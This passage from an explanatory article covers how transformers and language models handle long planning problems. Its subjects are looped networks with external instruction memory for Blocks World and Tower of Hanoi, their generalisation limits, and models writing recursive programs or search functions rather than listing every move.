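With 50 relevant tokens and Δ = 5, this share falls to half when there are about 7,400 irrelevant tokens. As the share shrinks, the chance of choosing the right next token falls towards that of a random guess. The proof covers a simplified transformer with one layer and a fixed Δ, so it does not show how quickly this happens in a real model.

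Their remedy is to keep the text in an outside memory and show the network only the part it needs. An ordinary program runs the network in a loop. In each round, the network reads one instruction and writes an action, a new instruction and a pointer, which is the number of the instruction to read next. A pointer of −1 ends the run. (*LEAD* (2026) also includes a version of Tower of Hanoi in which a language model sees only the current state and writes one move and the next state.)

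In a six-block example of the loop, the first instruction says to unstack and lists the current stack from bottom to top as 1, 6, 2, 5, 4, 3, followed by the goal stack. The network writes that block 3 should move, then writes a new instruction in which the stack is 1, 6, 2, 5, 4. After six rounds the stack is empty, and six more rounds build the goal stack from the bottom up. Futuhi and Sturtevant supplied this strategy through the training examples, each of which shows one round. The network also doesn't have to follow a chain of "on" links to find the top block, because that block is always last in the list.

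Futuhi and Sturtevant trained the Blocks World network, which has about 25 million weights, from scratch on 500 random problems at each size from 5 to 40 blocks. It solved all 1,800 test problems, 50 new ones at each size. When the problems had several starting stacks instead of one, a network solved all but two. The researchers had the same success with the pancake puzzle, in which a player sorts a stack of pancakes by repeatedly turning over the top part.

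Every test size was also a training size, so these scores measure performance on new problems but not on larger ones. Training on fewer problems shows how much the network depended on examples of each size. The table gives the network's success rate with a single starting stack.

| Training problems per size | 6 blocks | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
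| 5 | 94% | 76% | 0% |

Futuhi and Sturtevant report in an appendix that the network does not generalise to more blocks, because it has never learned the names of the additional ones. Giving just one block an unfamiliar number makes it fail. Sarrof and colleagues avoided this problem in plan checking by drawing names at random from a large pool during training. Futuhi and Sturtevant's network also accepts at most 256 tokens, which is too few for 100 blocks, since the first round alone would involve 400 block names.

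### A million moves from 240 instructions

For Tower of Hanoi, the training examples follow the standard recursive method:

hanoi(n, from, to, spare) = hanoi(n − 1, from, spare, to), then move disk n, then hanoi(n − 1, spare, to, from)

The network replaces the instruction to move three disks from peg 1 to peg 3 with three new instructions. The first moves two disks from peg 1 to peg 2, the second moves disk 3 to peg 3, and the third moves the two disks from peg 2 to peg 3. The network can do this without a record of where all the disks are, because the outstanding instructions determine the remaining moves.

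Futuhi and Sturtevant first trained this network on instructions for 1 to 15 disks, leaving some out at random. It solved 92% of the puzzles when they left out 5%, and 41% when they left out half. Most failures came from arithmetic errors in the pointers. When an ordinary program did the arithmetic instead, the network solved every puzzle. With this change, the number of training examples it needed grew only in proportion to the number of disks, while the length of the solutions doubled with each added disk.

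The arithmetic is unnecessary because the network only needs the most recent outstanding instruction. The memory can therefore be a stack without pointers, where the program adds and removes instructions at the top. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained this version on instructions for 1 to 20 disks, leaving out 15%, and it solved the puzzle at all 20 sizes. Again, no test puzzle was larger than those in training.

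The solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves, but there are at most 240 different instructions, 120 for moving a group of disks and 120 for moving a single one. The network always chooses its most probable output, so it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same instruction, and its errors are not independent. If it answers all 240 correctly once, it can complete the solution without an error. With independent errors, it would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million to succeed even half the time. A model that rereads its whole earlier text has no guarantee of repeating its correct answers, because its input is different at every step.

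### Writing a program instead of the steps

A language model can also write the general method as a program and let a computer carry it out. Clearing a block takes one recursive function:

clear(x): if some block y is on x, then clear(y), take y off x, and put y on the table

This function is Mao and colleagues' regression rule written as code, with its calls to itself taking the place of "above". The model writes the same short function for a tower of five blocks or five thousand, so the length of its text and its risk of error no longer grow with the problem. A person can also prove the function correct for every height, since each call moves one block closer to the top.

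*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends tests that accept solutions in other forms, to separate understanding an algorithm from carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues accepted only complete lists of moves, so a model that could have written a correct recursive function for Tower of Hanoi still scored zero if it made one mistake among a thousand moves. Corrêa and colleagues also disabled tools. Their results and those of Bohnet and colleagues therefore measure how reliably models carry out long procedures, and do not set an upper limit on what the same models could solve by running code.

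Code can also help a model describe a large problem. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) studies models that write a formal description of a problem for a planner to solve. In one example, 100 blocks are in two stacks, with the odd-numbered blocks in one and the even-numbered blocks in the other, both in order. A person can explain this in two sentences, but the formal description needs 98 "on" facts, which a short loop can generate.

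A model that writes a correct program for a well-known puzzle may be repeating one from its training data. The recursive solution to Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, and so is the strategy of taking every tower apart in Blocks World. Such a program works at every size, but its success does not show whether the model discovered the method. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised Blocks World from its structure, even when the names were replaced with random strings.

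In some domains, such as Sokoban, no short program chooses each action directly. A language model can still write functions that list the possible moves and check whether the goal has been reached, and an ordinary search can use these to find a solution. Katz and colleagues proposed this approach in 2024 because calling a language model at every step of a search is slow and expensive. The same functions can be used for larger puzzles, but the search may take exponentially longer.
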